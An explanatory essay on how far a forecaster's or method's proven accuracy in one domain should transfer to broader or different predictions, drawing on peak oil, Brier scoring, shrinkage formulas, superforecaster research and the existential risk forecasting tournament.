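# How far a forecaster's success in a narrow domain should transfer to broader predictions

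## What it means for success at prediction to transfer

Transfer, in forecasting, is the extent to which accuracy on one kind of question carries over to another. It matters when someone has predicted well in a narrow domain and other people want answers about a wider one. Oil is the standard example. M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, forecast in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956) that oil output would peak between about 1965 and 1970 in the United States and at about 2000 worldwide. American output did peak in 1970. A writer in the Los Angeles Times (1999) called that forecast "astonishingly accurate" and then turned to a newer prediction, made by two other geologists with similar techniques, that world production would peak before 2010. World output instead set new records in almost every year up to 2018, as Vaclav Smil recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case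 of Apocalypic Thinking*.

People had some reason to extend their trust from Hubbert's US oil forecast to his world forecast. He had publicly predicted the US peak more than a decade ahead, and he got the date right. How much that should have counted for the world's oil is harder to say, and it depends partly on what exactly had succeeded.

### Person, method or fitted model

The credit for a good forecast can belong to a person, to a method that anyone could apply, or to one particular fitted model.

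*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) defines a person's forecasting skill as consistently strong performance relative to other forecasters over many questions, which leaves less room for luck. The Good Judgment Project gave the name "superforecasters" to the top 2% of participants by accuracy in its forecasting tournaments, where each season lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions. If a superforecaster does well on a new subject, the likely reason is some general habit of judgement, since the facts are different.

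Hubbert forecast oil production by fitting a curve. Output of a finite resource starts at zero, rises, and must return to zero, and the area under the curve is the total amount that anyone will ever extract. The method is easy to apply elsewhere, and a University of Chicago web page lets visitors fit such a curve to American oil, world oil or whale oil by adjusting the peak year, the width of the peak and the total. But the method needs an estimate of the total. Hubbert's predicted American peak moved from 1965 to 1970 when he raised the total from 150 to 200 billion barrels, so some of the credit for his success belongs to whoever estimated the total.

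A fitted model is a method whose settings someone has fixed using particular data. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* (Alpers and Westphal, 2026) illustrates why the distinction between model and method matters with a hospital that builds a risk model on its patients from 1990 to 2000. If the hospital leaves the model unchanged, the time between the data and the patients being assessed grows every year. If it refits the model each year on the latest ten years of data, that gap stays the same. Good results from yearly refitting would therefore be little evidence of how well the unchanged model predicts.

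The source domain is the bounded setting in which a forecaster or method has been tested. The target domain is the wider or different setting in which someone now wants to rely on the forecaster's or method's predictions. Transfer is how much of the accuracy shown in the source domain remains in the target domain. A track record is the full set of past predictions that can be scored, including failures.

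A forecaster who succeeds in the source domain already predicts new cases well, as long as they are of the same sort. Statisticians usually test a model by fitting it on part of the data and predicting the rest. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) contrasts this with testing out of domain, where the new cases come from a different distribution, as when an economist forecasts how many people in one Indian village will take up small loans from data on other villages. Passing the ordinary test shows that a model has not merely memorised its data, but it doesn't show how well the model will predict in another village.

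Domains can also be narrower than they look. On questions about world events in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), the same AI forecasters averaged 49.1 on culture, 49.8 on weather and 63.2 on health, on an index where higher is better. Some of that spread may arise because questions are harder in some fields, which is one reason to choose a scoring method carefully.

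### Keeping score

The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything always scores 0.25.

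Because the score squares each error, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose five events each have a true probability of 0.8, and four of them happen. Forecasting 0.8 every time gives an average squared error of 0.16. The bolder forecast of 1.0 every time gives 0.20, which is worse.

To interpret a forecaster's score, one needs to know what a baseline, a simple rule such as "no change" or "continue the trend", would have scored on the same questions. The meteorologist Glenn Brier gave an example in the paper that introduced the score, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). A forecaster gave ten probabilities of rain, and it rained three times. Brier summed over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the ones used here. Halved, the forecaster's score was 0.095. Someone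 who knew only that it rains on three days in ten would have said 0.3 every time and scored 0.21. The forecaster's error was a little less than half of this baseline's.

Meteorologists reserve the word "skill" for this relative measure. The World Meteorological Organization's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research* lists chance, persistence (tomorrow will be like today) and the long-run climate average as the usual references, and notes that forecasts can be accurate simply because the weather is easy to predict. A forecaster who predicts clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season will almost always be right, but that record doesn't show that they could forecast the weather in Scotland.

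Any comparison between a source and a target domain has the same difficulty, because the target may be easier or harder for everybody. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) adjusts for this by dividing a model's error in the target domain by roughly the lowest error that any of the competing methods could reach there. A result of 1 means the model did about as well as the best of those methods could, while a result of 3 means its error was about three times as large.

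Forecasters are calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use. Calibration alone is not enough to make someone a good forecaster, since a person who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day is calibrated but cannot tell wet days from dry ones.

### Five ways of going beyond the test

"Beyond the source domain" can mean quite different things. A prediction can go beyond its test in at least these ways:

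- Later in time: a commuter who timed the bus all spring relies on the same timings in autumn.
- To another place or case: a gardener who knows when tomatoes ripen at home predicts when they will ripen in a friend's garden two hundred miles north.
- Beyond the range: a driver who knows the car's stopping distance at 30 and 50 kilometres an hour guesses the distance at 130.
- From a part to the whole: a shopkeeper whose own sales fell in June predicts a bad month for the whole town.
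- From a measured quantity to the thing it stands for: a teacher predicts from a spelling test how well a pupil will write.

Parts of this list date back at least to 1963, when Campbell and Stanley, quoted in *External Validity* (2015), asked to which populations, settings and measurements an experimental result can be generalised. Medical researchers commonly separate three kinds of test for a prediction rule: in the same hospital in a later period, in a different hospital or country, and on a very different sort of patient, such as children when the rule came from adults. According to *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, the more the new patients differ from the old ones, the stronger the test. Alpers and Westphal read 90 papers from 2021 that appeared to test a model on outside patients, and found that only 55.6% specifically described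 the kind of transfer they were testing.

People tend to overlook the passage of time when they ask whether accuracy will transfer, yet it can make predictions much worse. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes this happening to EuroSCORE, a model that estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start of the period, the model predicted an average risk of 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6% and 2.8% died. Its calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, had steadily worsened, but it still sorted high-risk from low-risk patients about as well as before. Whether the model still worked therefore depended on which of these a surgeon meant.

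Researchers can test whether a model transfers across time or place by hiding the last five years of data, or one hospital's, and checking the model's predictions against what they hid. This is often impossible for the other steps. There is only one world oil supply, so nobody can fit a curve to several and test it on another, and there are no data for testing predictions about cases more extreme than any on record.

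AI forecasting offers a current example of inferring a skill from a measure of it. ForecastBench scores AI systems against superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, written some months earlier, gives reasons to doubt that such scores show equal forecasting skill: the human score comes from a single round in 2024, the AI systems answer different questions, and many of those questions are about weather, sport or financial data, where fast access to data accounts for much of a forecaster's success. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Institute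 also concedes that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable with time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, avoided that problem by comparing ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. The professionals came out ahead by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance. That makes the parity more believable, but neither test can show whether it extends to questions that take ten years to resolve.

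Real predictions usually take several of these steps at once. Hubbert's world forecast extended from a part to the whole and looked about four decades ahead. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate an AI model's error to its size, data and computing power. Using them to predict future systems means going beyond the range of the data they were fitted to, and most readers also want to know about the systems' abilities, which the formulas do not measure.

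### How much to raise one's confidence

If a forecaster or method has been accurate in domain A, how much more confident should we be in its predictions about domain B than if it had no record?

Suppose a forecaster gives 0.9 to some event in B, and the best baseline for B gives 0.3. A reader who fully trusts the forecaster's record adopts 0.9, while one who ignores it stays close to 0.3, perhaps moving a little for a good argument, as they might for a stranger's. The value of the record is how much further it justifies moving toward 0.9. Transfer can also be measured with scores. Brier's rain forecaster removed about 55% of the baseline's error on rain. If the same person removed 20% of the baseline's error on a new subject, a bit over a third of the skill would have transferred. The share would be negative if the forecaster did worse than the baseline on the new subject.

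Trusting fully is a poor general policy because whatever made a forecaster accurate in A may be absent from B. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model that learned to detect hip fractures from X-ray images. Its c-statistic, the chance that it ranks a random patient with a fracture above a random patient without one, was 0.78, where 0.5 is no better than chance. When researchers compared patients who were alike in age, pain and other personal details, the c-statistic fell to 0.67. When they also matched patients on factors such as the type of scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52. Much of the model's accuracy came from how the hospital handled its patients, which may differ at another hospital.

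The best performer in A also doesn't reliably stay the best in B. Andrews and colleagues had several methods predict how much sure money a person would accept in place of a gamble. When tested on people from the same group they were fitted to, two flexible machine-learning methods slightly beat the standard economic theories in most cases. Across groups, the theories were less prone to large errors. The error of cumulative prospect theory, a standard account of how people weigh risks, was mostly between 1.02 and 2.62 times the best achievable error, while the range for a random forest, one of the machine-learning methods, was 1.02 to 6.42. But the gap nearly disappeared where the different groups had faced the same gambles, so the machine-learning methods' larger errors seem to have come mainly from unfamiliar gambles and much less from unfamiliar people.

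A track record should carry some weight outside the domain where it was earned. Every prediction concerns a later time than the forecaster's past tests, so someone who refused to go beyond the source domain at all could never use a track record. Accuracy also often survives in part. Across 104 models for predicting heart disease, Van Calster and colleagues report a median c-statistic of 0.76 on the data used to build them and 0.64 on new patients. Chance is 0.5, so the models kept roughly half of their advantage over it. About a third of the drop came from the new patients being more alike, which makes them harder to tell apart. The models still provided real information about new patients, but anyone who expected them to score 0.76 again would have been badly overconfident.

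Half is not a rule of thumb for other fields, but Andrews and colleagues offer a way to estimate the figure. They fit a method on some known domains, test it on the others, and use the spread of errors to forecast the errors in an unseen domain. In its basic form, this assumes that the new domain is, in effect, drawn from the same population as the old ones. They relax the assumption somewhat, but the further the target is from the known domains, the less useful the spread of past errors is, and the more one has to know about why the forecasts succeeded.

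## Skill and luck: what a track record shows in its own domain

Some forecasts succeed by luck, which doesn't carry over to a new domain or even to next year's questions in the same one. Judging how far a forecaster's skill transfers therefore requires knowing how much of the track record came from skill.

### Selection and regression to the mean

Suppose 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin flips. The chance of getting all ten right is 1 in 1,024, so on average about one person does it. That person can't predict coins any better than the others, but theirs is the record we hear about. If they guess ten more flips, we should expect five right.

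This is a selection effect, because we are choosing whom to listen to by looking at who did well. Ten correct guesses would be impressive from someone we had picked beforehand, but they mean very little from the best of a thousand people. Requiring a full track record stops people from hiding bad guesses, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the coin guesser's full record is perfect. We also need to know how many other people tried, which we usually don't know outside organised tournaments.

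A top forecasting score usually takes some skill and some luck, so the people at the top of a ranking are on average both more skilled and luckier than the rest. In the next round they keep their skill but their luck is, on average, ordinary, so they tend to do well, though less well than before. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it happens even if nobody has become lazy or overconfident.

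A worse forecaster can outscore a better one by luck, even over many questions. Suppose each of a set of independent events has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster knows this and says 0.7 every time, while a rival says 0.6. The better forecaster's squared error is 0.07 smaller than the rival's when an event happens and 0.13 larger when it doesn't. Over ten questions, the better forecaster comes out ahead only if at least seven of the events happen, which has about a 65% chance. Over 100 questions, the better forecaster's chance of coming out ahead is still only about 84%.

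For example, one question in the Good Judgment Project's tournament asked whether there would be a lethal clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near 20%, roughly how often such clashes had happened in the past, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. According to *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014), teams with training in probability scored 0.72 on this question, worse than the 0.66 scored by untrained people working alone (as before, lower is better). Over the whole year, however, the trained teams were clearly more accurate.

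Contests that reward only the top places encourage people to gamble. Saying 1.0 for events with a 0.8 chance worsens a forecaster's average score, but if there are ten such events and they are independent, all ten happen about one time in nine, which gives the gambler a perfect score. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) argues that with 200 forecasters and ten questions, the top three may owe as much to luck as to skill, and that in some situations being closer to the true probabilities lowers the chance of finishing near the top. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) describes the opposite temptation in the World Cup prediction contests of the University of York's mathematics department. With a few games to go, MacKay protected a lead by giving more cautious probabilities than the calculated ones.

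### Shrinking a noisy record

There is a simple formula for how much of a good score to believe:

estimated skill = observed score / (1 + v/n)

Skill and score are both measured relative to the average forecaster. The number of questions is n, and v is the variance of luck on a single question divided by the variance of skill. If v is 50, luck on one question has 50 times the variance of skill. Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance of luck by n, so the ratio of luck to skill in the final average is v/n, and skill accounts for 1/(1 + v/n) of the variance in final scores.

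If v is 50 and a forecaster has scored 2 units above average over 100 questions, the estimated skill is 2/(1 + 0.5), or 1.33 units above average. If the same score came from only ten questions, the estimate would be 2/(1 + 5), or 0.33. With 1,000 questions it would be 1.90. The ten-question record is still some evidence of skill, but we should expect only about a sixth of its lead to persist in the next round.

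The formula assumes that skill and luck are independent and that both roughly follow bell curves. It also assumes that the average used is the right one for this forecaster. If a professional meteorologist enters a contest against passers-by, it makes more sense to pull the meteorologist's score towards the average for meteorologists than towards the contest average.

The value of v is high in fields where outcomes are hard to predict, or where forecasters are about equally good, because luck is then large relative to the differences in skill. Both conditions probably apply to the Wall Street Journal's yearly ranking of economic forecasters. Big Think pointed out that the 2012 ranking used four numbers (unemployment, growth and two measures of inflation) and that a different forecaster came first almost every year. With v at 50 and n at 4, a forecaster would keep about 7% of an observed lead.

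Even n can overstate the evidence, because questions are often related. The tournament's questions for autumn 2011 included whether Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt and whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister. A worsening euro crisis would make both more likely, so a forecaster who was lucky on one had a better chance of being lucky on the other. If the average correlation in luck between pairs of questions is r, then n questions count as only n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r at 0.05, 100 questions count as about 17, and the estimate of 1.33 above falls to about 0.5. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help much, since the effective number can't exceed 1/r, which is 20 in this case.

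### Bold forecasts that come true

People often become famous as forecasters for one surprising call, such as a crash nobody else expected. By the reasoning above, a single call should count for little. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, went further, arguing that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of *poor* forecasting ability. They derived this from a formal model and compared it with two laboratory experiments and the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists.

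The survey covers about 50 economists and comes out every six months. RealClearMarkets' *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011) describes how Denrell and Fang took the forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005, called an outcome extreme if it was 20% above or below the average prediction, and compared each economist's success at predicting extreme outcomes with the same economist's overall accuracy. The analyst with the most accurate extreme forecasts, both in number and as a proportion, had "by far, the worst forecasting record", they write in a passage that the blog post *Forecasting Charlatans* (2011) reproduces from the Boston Globe. One economist in the survey, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus was low, and credited a visit to a California jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. Warwick Business School notes that Sohn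 had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two periods.

The proposed explanation is that some people overreact to what they see. Extreme outcomes are rare, so forecasters who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them. Those who trust a striking anecdote predict them often and are occasionally right. The laboratory results fit this explanation, according to Denrell: the people who made wild predictions had a high tolerance for risk and for differing from others.

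A simplified model with made-up numbers shows how strong the effect can be. In it, the outcome follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and counts as extreme if it is more than 2 above normal, which happens about 2.3% of the time. Every forecaster gets a clue, equal to the outcome plus noise with the same standard deviation. The best forecast is half the clue, for the same reason that one shrinks a noisy record. A careful forecaster who halves the clue has a mean squared error of 0.5. An overreactor who takes the clue at face value has an error of 1, no better than someone who ignores the clue and always predicts "normal". But the overreactor predicts 64% of extreme outcomes, while the careful forecaster predicts only 6%. In a panel with equal numbers of each, the overreactors would make about ten out of every eleven correct extreme calls.

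This result depends on everyone having equally good clues. A third forecaster, whose clue has a tenth as much noise and who weighs it properly, has an error of about 0.09, by far the lowest, but still predicts 62% of the extreme outcomes, almost the same as the overreactor. So a correct extreme call is evidence of bad judgement if forecasters have similar information and differ mainly in how strongly they react to it. If they differ mainly in how good their information is, the same call is evidence in their favour. Economists who read much the same public statistics are probably closer to the first case. An outsider who doesn't know which case applies can check how many of a forecaster's extreme predictions failed. In the model, about 79% of the well-informed forecaster's extreme predictions come true, against 18% of the overreactor's.

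Average accuracy may be the wrong standard for someone whose job is to warn of disasters, because an average Brier score gives little credit for skill with rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions that have a 50% chance and 50 that have a 5% chance. A forecaster who is perfect on the rare events but useless on the rest scores about 0.125. One who has no special knowledge of the rare events but is moderately good on the rest gets a better score, about 0.1. A bank worried about crashes might reasonably prefer the first forecaster.

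But if the bank judges forecasters only on the crashes, someone who always predicts a crash will look skilled. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated a forecaster who made the best possible use of the available information and an "extremist" who always added 2.5 to that forecast. Over all 10,000 outcomes, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the good forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Over only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.61 against 2.12. The bank can avoid this problem by selecting cases by what was forecast instead of by what happened. It would take every occasion on which a person predicted a crash and count how many crashes followed.

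Denrell and Fang's survey evidence is fairly thin. A critic writing on Daily Speculations, a website about markets, complained that it covers only three years, which is at most seven rounds of a half-yearly survey. Bold forecasts may also have a cause other than poor judgement. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, studied the same newspaper's panel and noted a suggestion from earlier research that professionals may have incentives to make more extreme forecasts than accuracy alone would justify. An unknown economist gains a lot from being the only one who was right, and loses little by being wrong along with several others. A bold forecaster may therefore have good judgement but publish a more extreme forecast than they believe. This makes little difference to readers, since the published forecast is too extreme either way.

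### Superforecasters from one year to the next

In the Good Judgment Project, which asked questions about world politics and economics, forecasters' accuracy persisted from year to year more than luck alone would explain. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports two figures from the book *Superforecasting*: the correlation between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next was about 0.65, and roughly 70% of superforecasters, the top 2%, kept that status the following year. With luck alone, the correlation would be about zero and only about 2% of superforecasters would keep their status. A review of the book on the blog Slate Star Codex used these figures to reject the possibility that superforecasters were just the luckiest of many random guessers.

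Differences in accuracy also appeared early and lasted. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, followed 743 people who answered an average of 121 questions each over two years. After the first 25 questions had closed, they identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, who had attempted about 15 questions on average by then. The two groups stayed about 0.54 standard deviations apart over the remaining questions. People could choose which questions to answer, so the researchers compared each score with other people's scores on the same question to keep anyone from doing well just by picking easy ones. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistent scores were across questions, was 0.88 out of a maximum of 1.

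If the shrinkage formula's assumptions hold, the 0.65 and the 0.88 are both estimates of 1/(1 + v/n), so each gives a value for v. An alpha of 0.88 over 121 questions gives about 16, and a correlation of 0.65 between two years of about 60 questions each gives about 32. The second figure may be higher because people's effort and circumstances can change between years, or because luck shared among related questions in one year didn't recur in the other. With v between 16 and 32, someone who had answered 100 of these questions should keep about 76% to 86% of their lead. That is good evidence of skill, though it applies to this kind of question and this mix of volunteers.

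The superforecasters did better than the formula would predict. With a correlation of 0.65, a group picked for its high scores should lose about a third of its lead the next year, but the top 60 forecasters from the first year showed no sign of regression to the mean in the second. Also, 70% of superforecasters kept their status, whereas a correlation of 0.65 would keep only about 27% of the top 2% in place if scores followed a bell curve.

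The most likely reason is that the organisers changed these people's circumstances. After the first year they put the 60 into five elite teams of 12, whose members could share information and criticise each other's reasoning. The members also worked much harder than other participants. Mellers and colleagues report that they made 7.8 predictions per question, against 1.6 in ordinary teams, and answered 95 questions on average, against 61. In the first week a question was open, their average score was about 0.13, while ordinary teams scored 0.19 or 0.20. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". To separate the effect of selection from the effect of the teams, the project would have had to leave a random half of the top forecasters outside them.

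Elite teams can't explain all of the stability, however. Mellers and colleagues left members of those teams out of the analysis of the 743 forecasters, and including them did not change the results. But ordinary participants also had different working conditions. The project had randomly put some in regular teams and given some training, and they kept the same arrangement in the second year if the project still offered it. Accuracy correlated 0.30 with being in a team and 0.17 with training. Some of the lasting gap between good and bad forecasters therefore probably came from lasting differences in their working conditions. This hardly matters for predicting next year's scores in the same tournament. It matters more if somebody hires a superforecaster to work alone on a different kind of problem, because the forecaster may no longer have the teammates, or perhaps the motivation to revise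 a forecast eight times.

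## Person to person's other subjects: does forecasting skill generalise?

Suppose someone with a good record on elections and treaties starts giving opinions on new drugs, or on how fast AI will improve. The argument for believing them has three premises:

- Their record shows skill, and luck explains little of it.
- The skill is general. It consists of habits such as keeping an open mind, starting from how often similar events have happened, and updating as news arrives.
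- Questions on the new subject reward the same habits.

The superforecasters' stable scores from year to year are good evidence of skill. It is harder to show that the skill is general, and harder still to show that it will help with a new subject. The same habit can help in one field and hurt in another. For example, someone who expects most things to stay as they are will predict national borders well and the first weeks of an epidemic badly.

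*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports that superforecasters put in more effort and worked in elite teams, but also scored higher on tests of intelligence and open-mindedness and made finer distinctions between probabilities. Unlike an elite team, these traits presumably stay with a person who moves to a new subject.

Intelligence alone can't explain much transfer of forecasting skill between fields. Its correlation with accuracy in the tournament was only 0.23. If it correlated equally with accuracy in another field, and nothing else linked the two fields, accuracy in one would correlate with accuracy in the other at 0.23 × 0.23, or about 0.05.

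### How much of a lead survives a change of subject

The shrinkage formula needs only one more term to cover a second domain:

estimated skill in B = r × observed score in A / (1 + v/n)

Here r is the correlation between people's skill in A and their skill in B. It is 1 if the same people are good at both to the same degree, and 0 if skill in A gives no information about skill in B. As before, n is the number of questions in A, and v is the ratio of the variance of luck on one question to the variance of skill. The formula assumes people differ in skill about as much in B as in A, so a unit means the same in both.

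A forecaster who scores 2 units above average over 100 questions, with v at 50, has an estimated skill of 1.33 in A. If r is 0.3, the estimate for B is 0.4. If a unit is one standard deviation of skill, this person is probably better than about 91% of other forecasters in A and 66% in B.

A longer record in A can't make up for a low r. With 1,000 questions instead of 100, the estimate for B rises only from 0.4 to 0.57, and with an unlimited number it stops at 0.6. When r is low, a few questions in B are much more useful than many more in A. With r at 0.3, even perfect knowledge of someone's skill in A accounts for only 9% of the variance in skill in B (0.3 squared). If v is 50 in B as well, five questions in B would account for as much. With r at 0.8, matching perfect knowledge of A would take almost 90. So anyone who doubts that a forecaster's skill will transfer should probably ask for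 a handful of short-term predictions on the new subject before studying the old record further.

The value of r also depends on the group. If a crowd includes people who don't know what a 20% chance means, they will do badly on every subject, and r will be fairly high. People who all have the basic skills differ mostly in their knowledge of particular subjects, so r will be lower among them. The lower value applies when choosing between two superforecasters. The formula also only compares people with each other, so a forecaster can be well above average in B and still do worse than a simple baseline if B is hard for everyone.

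### Good judgement in the laboratory

The Good Judgment Project gives some support to the idea of a general skill, though all its questions were about world affairs. They covered too many topics for anyone to have been a specialist in all of them, and the superforecasters came from fields as different as pharmacy, photography and law. Mellers and colleagues cite a comparison in which the superforecasters outperformed US intelligence analysts by roughly 30% on the same questions.

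Mellers and colleagues gave superforecasters tasks that involved no forecasting, in two online surveys six months apart. The first survey had 173 superforecasters, 75 ordinary forecasters from the same tournaments and 92 undergraduates with no forecasting experience. The second had 67, 90 and 186, respectively. The tasks measured coherence (whether answers obey the rules of probability), consistency (whether someone judges similar cases alike) and discrimination (whether they judge different cases differently).

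In one of the coherence problems, participants estimated the chance that a woman with a positive breast cancer screening test has cancer. They were told that 1% of women screened at age 40 have cancer, and that the test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. Out of 10,000 women, 80 of the 100 with cancer test positive, and so do about 950 of the 9,900 without it, so the answer is 80 out of 1,030, or about 8%. Forty percent of superforecasters got this right, compared with 18% of ordinary forecasters and 11% of undergraduates. The superforecasters did better on all five problems of this type, but when they got one wrong, they were generally about as far off as everyone else who got it wrong.

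In the tests of consistency and discrimination, people read sentences such as "It is likely that China will seize control of Second Thomas Shoal", then gave their best estimate of the probability the wording meant and the lowest and highest probabilities it could mean. Superforecasters chose narrower ranges. In the second survey, their range for "almost certain" was 20 percentage points wide on average, against 32 for ordinary forecasters and 39 for undergraduates. They also gave "almost certain" and "almost impossible" probabilities that were further apart. On another measure of consistency, keeping a phrase's meaning the same across different events, they did no better than the other groups.

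When Mellers and colleagues combined the tasks into a single score, it correlated 0.46 with being a superforecaster in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. Correcting for measurement error raised these correlations to 0.73 and a little over 0.8. They concluded that good judgement may be more unified than psychologists had supposed.

None of this measured forecasting on a new subject. The laboratory problems supplied every fact needed, and people only had to combine them correctly. Someone forecasting whether a drug will win approval must also find out which facts matter, and that's where a newcomer to the field is weakest.

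The corrected correlations also depend on the assumption that the combined score's low reliability reflects noise. The correction divides by the square root of that reliability, which must have been about 0.4 in the first survey and 0.5 in the second to produce these figures. (The tournament scores had a reliability of 0.88.) But reliability would also be low if the tasks measured several different abilities, and then the corrected figures would exaggerate how unified good judgement is. The direct correlations between coherence, consistency and discrimination averaged only 0.20.

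The samples also make the relationship look stronger. Half of the people in the first survey came from the top 2% of forecasters, which raises the correlation above what a cross-section of forecasters would show. The ordinary forecasters had worked alone and without training in probability, so some of the superforecasters' advantage on the screening problem may have come from what they had learned in the tournament.

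### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A more direct test began in 2022, when 169 superforecasters and domain experts predicted events related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results for the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. In the table, MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU consists of exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

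| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% chance of the actual result | 21.4% | Higher than expected |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | Higher than expected |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | Higher than expected |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | AI reached it in July 2025 |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
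| CO₂ captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

In all six rows, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts. This made them less wrong about climate technology and more wrong about AI. On the Olympiad forecasts alone, the Brier scores are about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, both far worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5.

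Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which the Institute could not distinguish from chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose scores were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's. But the individual forecasters did not beat two simple baselines, "no change" and "continue the trend". Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat "continue the trend".

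These results fit the suggestion that r depends on the group. The participants had much more general ability than the public. Within the tournament, where nearly everyone had that ability, being a superforecaster made little difference to accuracy overall and had a negative effect on AI questions.

The mistakes on the four AI questions are not independent, since rapid progress in language models would make all four forecasts wrong. On their own, they could be one piece of bad luck. But superforecasters kept making the same mistake afterwards. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, along with the general public, had underestimated progress the most. For example, they had expected OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, to have a combined revenue of $90 billion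 a year by the end of 2026, but the total had reached $100 billion by July.

Experts on AI did better, according to Todd, though they still expected slower progress than occurred. They have also made very large errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven of the most famous in mathematics, until about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Knowing the subject seems to have helped more than general forecasting skill, but it did not make people good at predicting AI.

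### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The Institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero.

Short-run accuracy could still be a guide to long-run accuracy. In the formula, r relates accuracy in one domain to accuracy in another, but the Institute could only relate accuracy to opinions, because nobody knows yet who is right about 2100. Suppose the best estimate of some risk is 5%. Accurate forecasters all say about 5%, while inaccurate ones say anything from 0.1% to 50%, and are too low as often as too high. Skill would then transfer completely, but accurate people's estimates would only be closer together, not higher or lower on average than other people's.

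Participants' short-run forecasting records can't settle the argument about long-term risk, because the most accurate quarter expressed much the same range of worry as the rest.

The tournament could also have missed a weak relationship. The participants were all selected for ability or knowledge, so they probably differed little in skill, which makes v large. If v was 300, about ten times the higher estimate for the Good Judgment Project, the reliability of scores on 38 questions would be about 0.11, and a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and opinion would appear in the data as about 0.1. With 169 people, chance alone produces a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in five.

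More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The 2030 questions will help to show whether forecasters who were accurate over three years are also accurate over eight, though 2100 will still be 70 years away.

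### Experts outside their own field

Philosophers have discussed the more general problem of how people should decide whom to believe on matters they can't judge for themselves. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) considers a layperson faced with two experts who disagree. The layperson can listen to their arguments, count how many other experts take each side, or check their credentials, biases and track records. Goldman was fairly optimistic about track records, because laypeople can easily check some predictions they couldn't make themselves. For example, few people can calculate when the next eclipse will happen, but anyone can see whether it happens when predicted.

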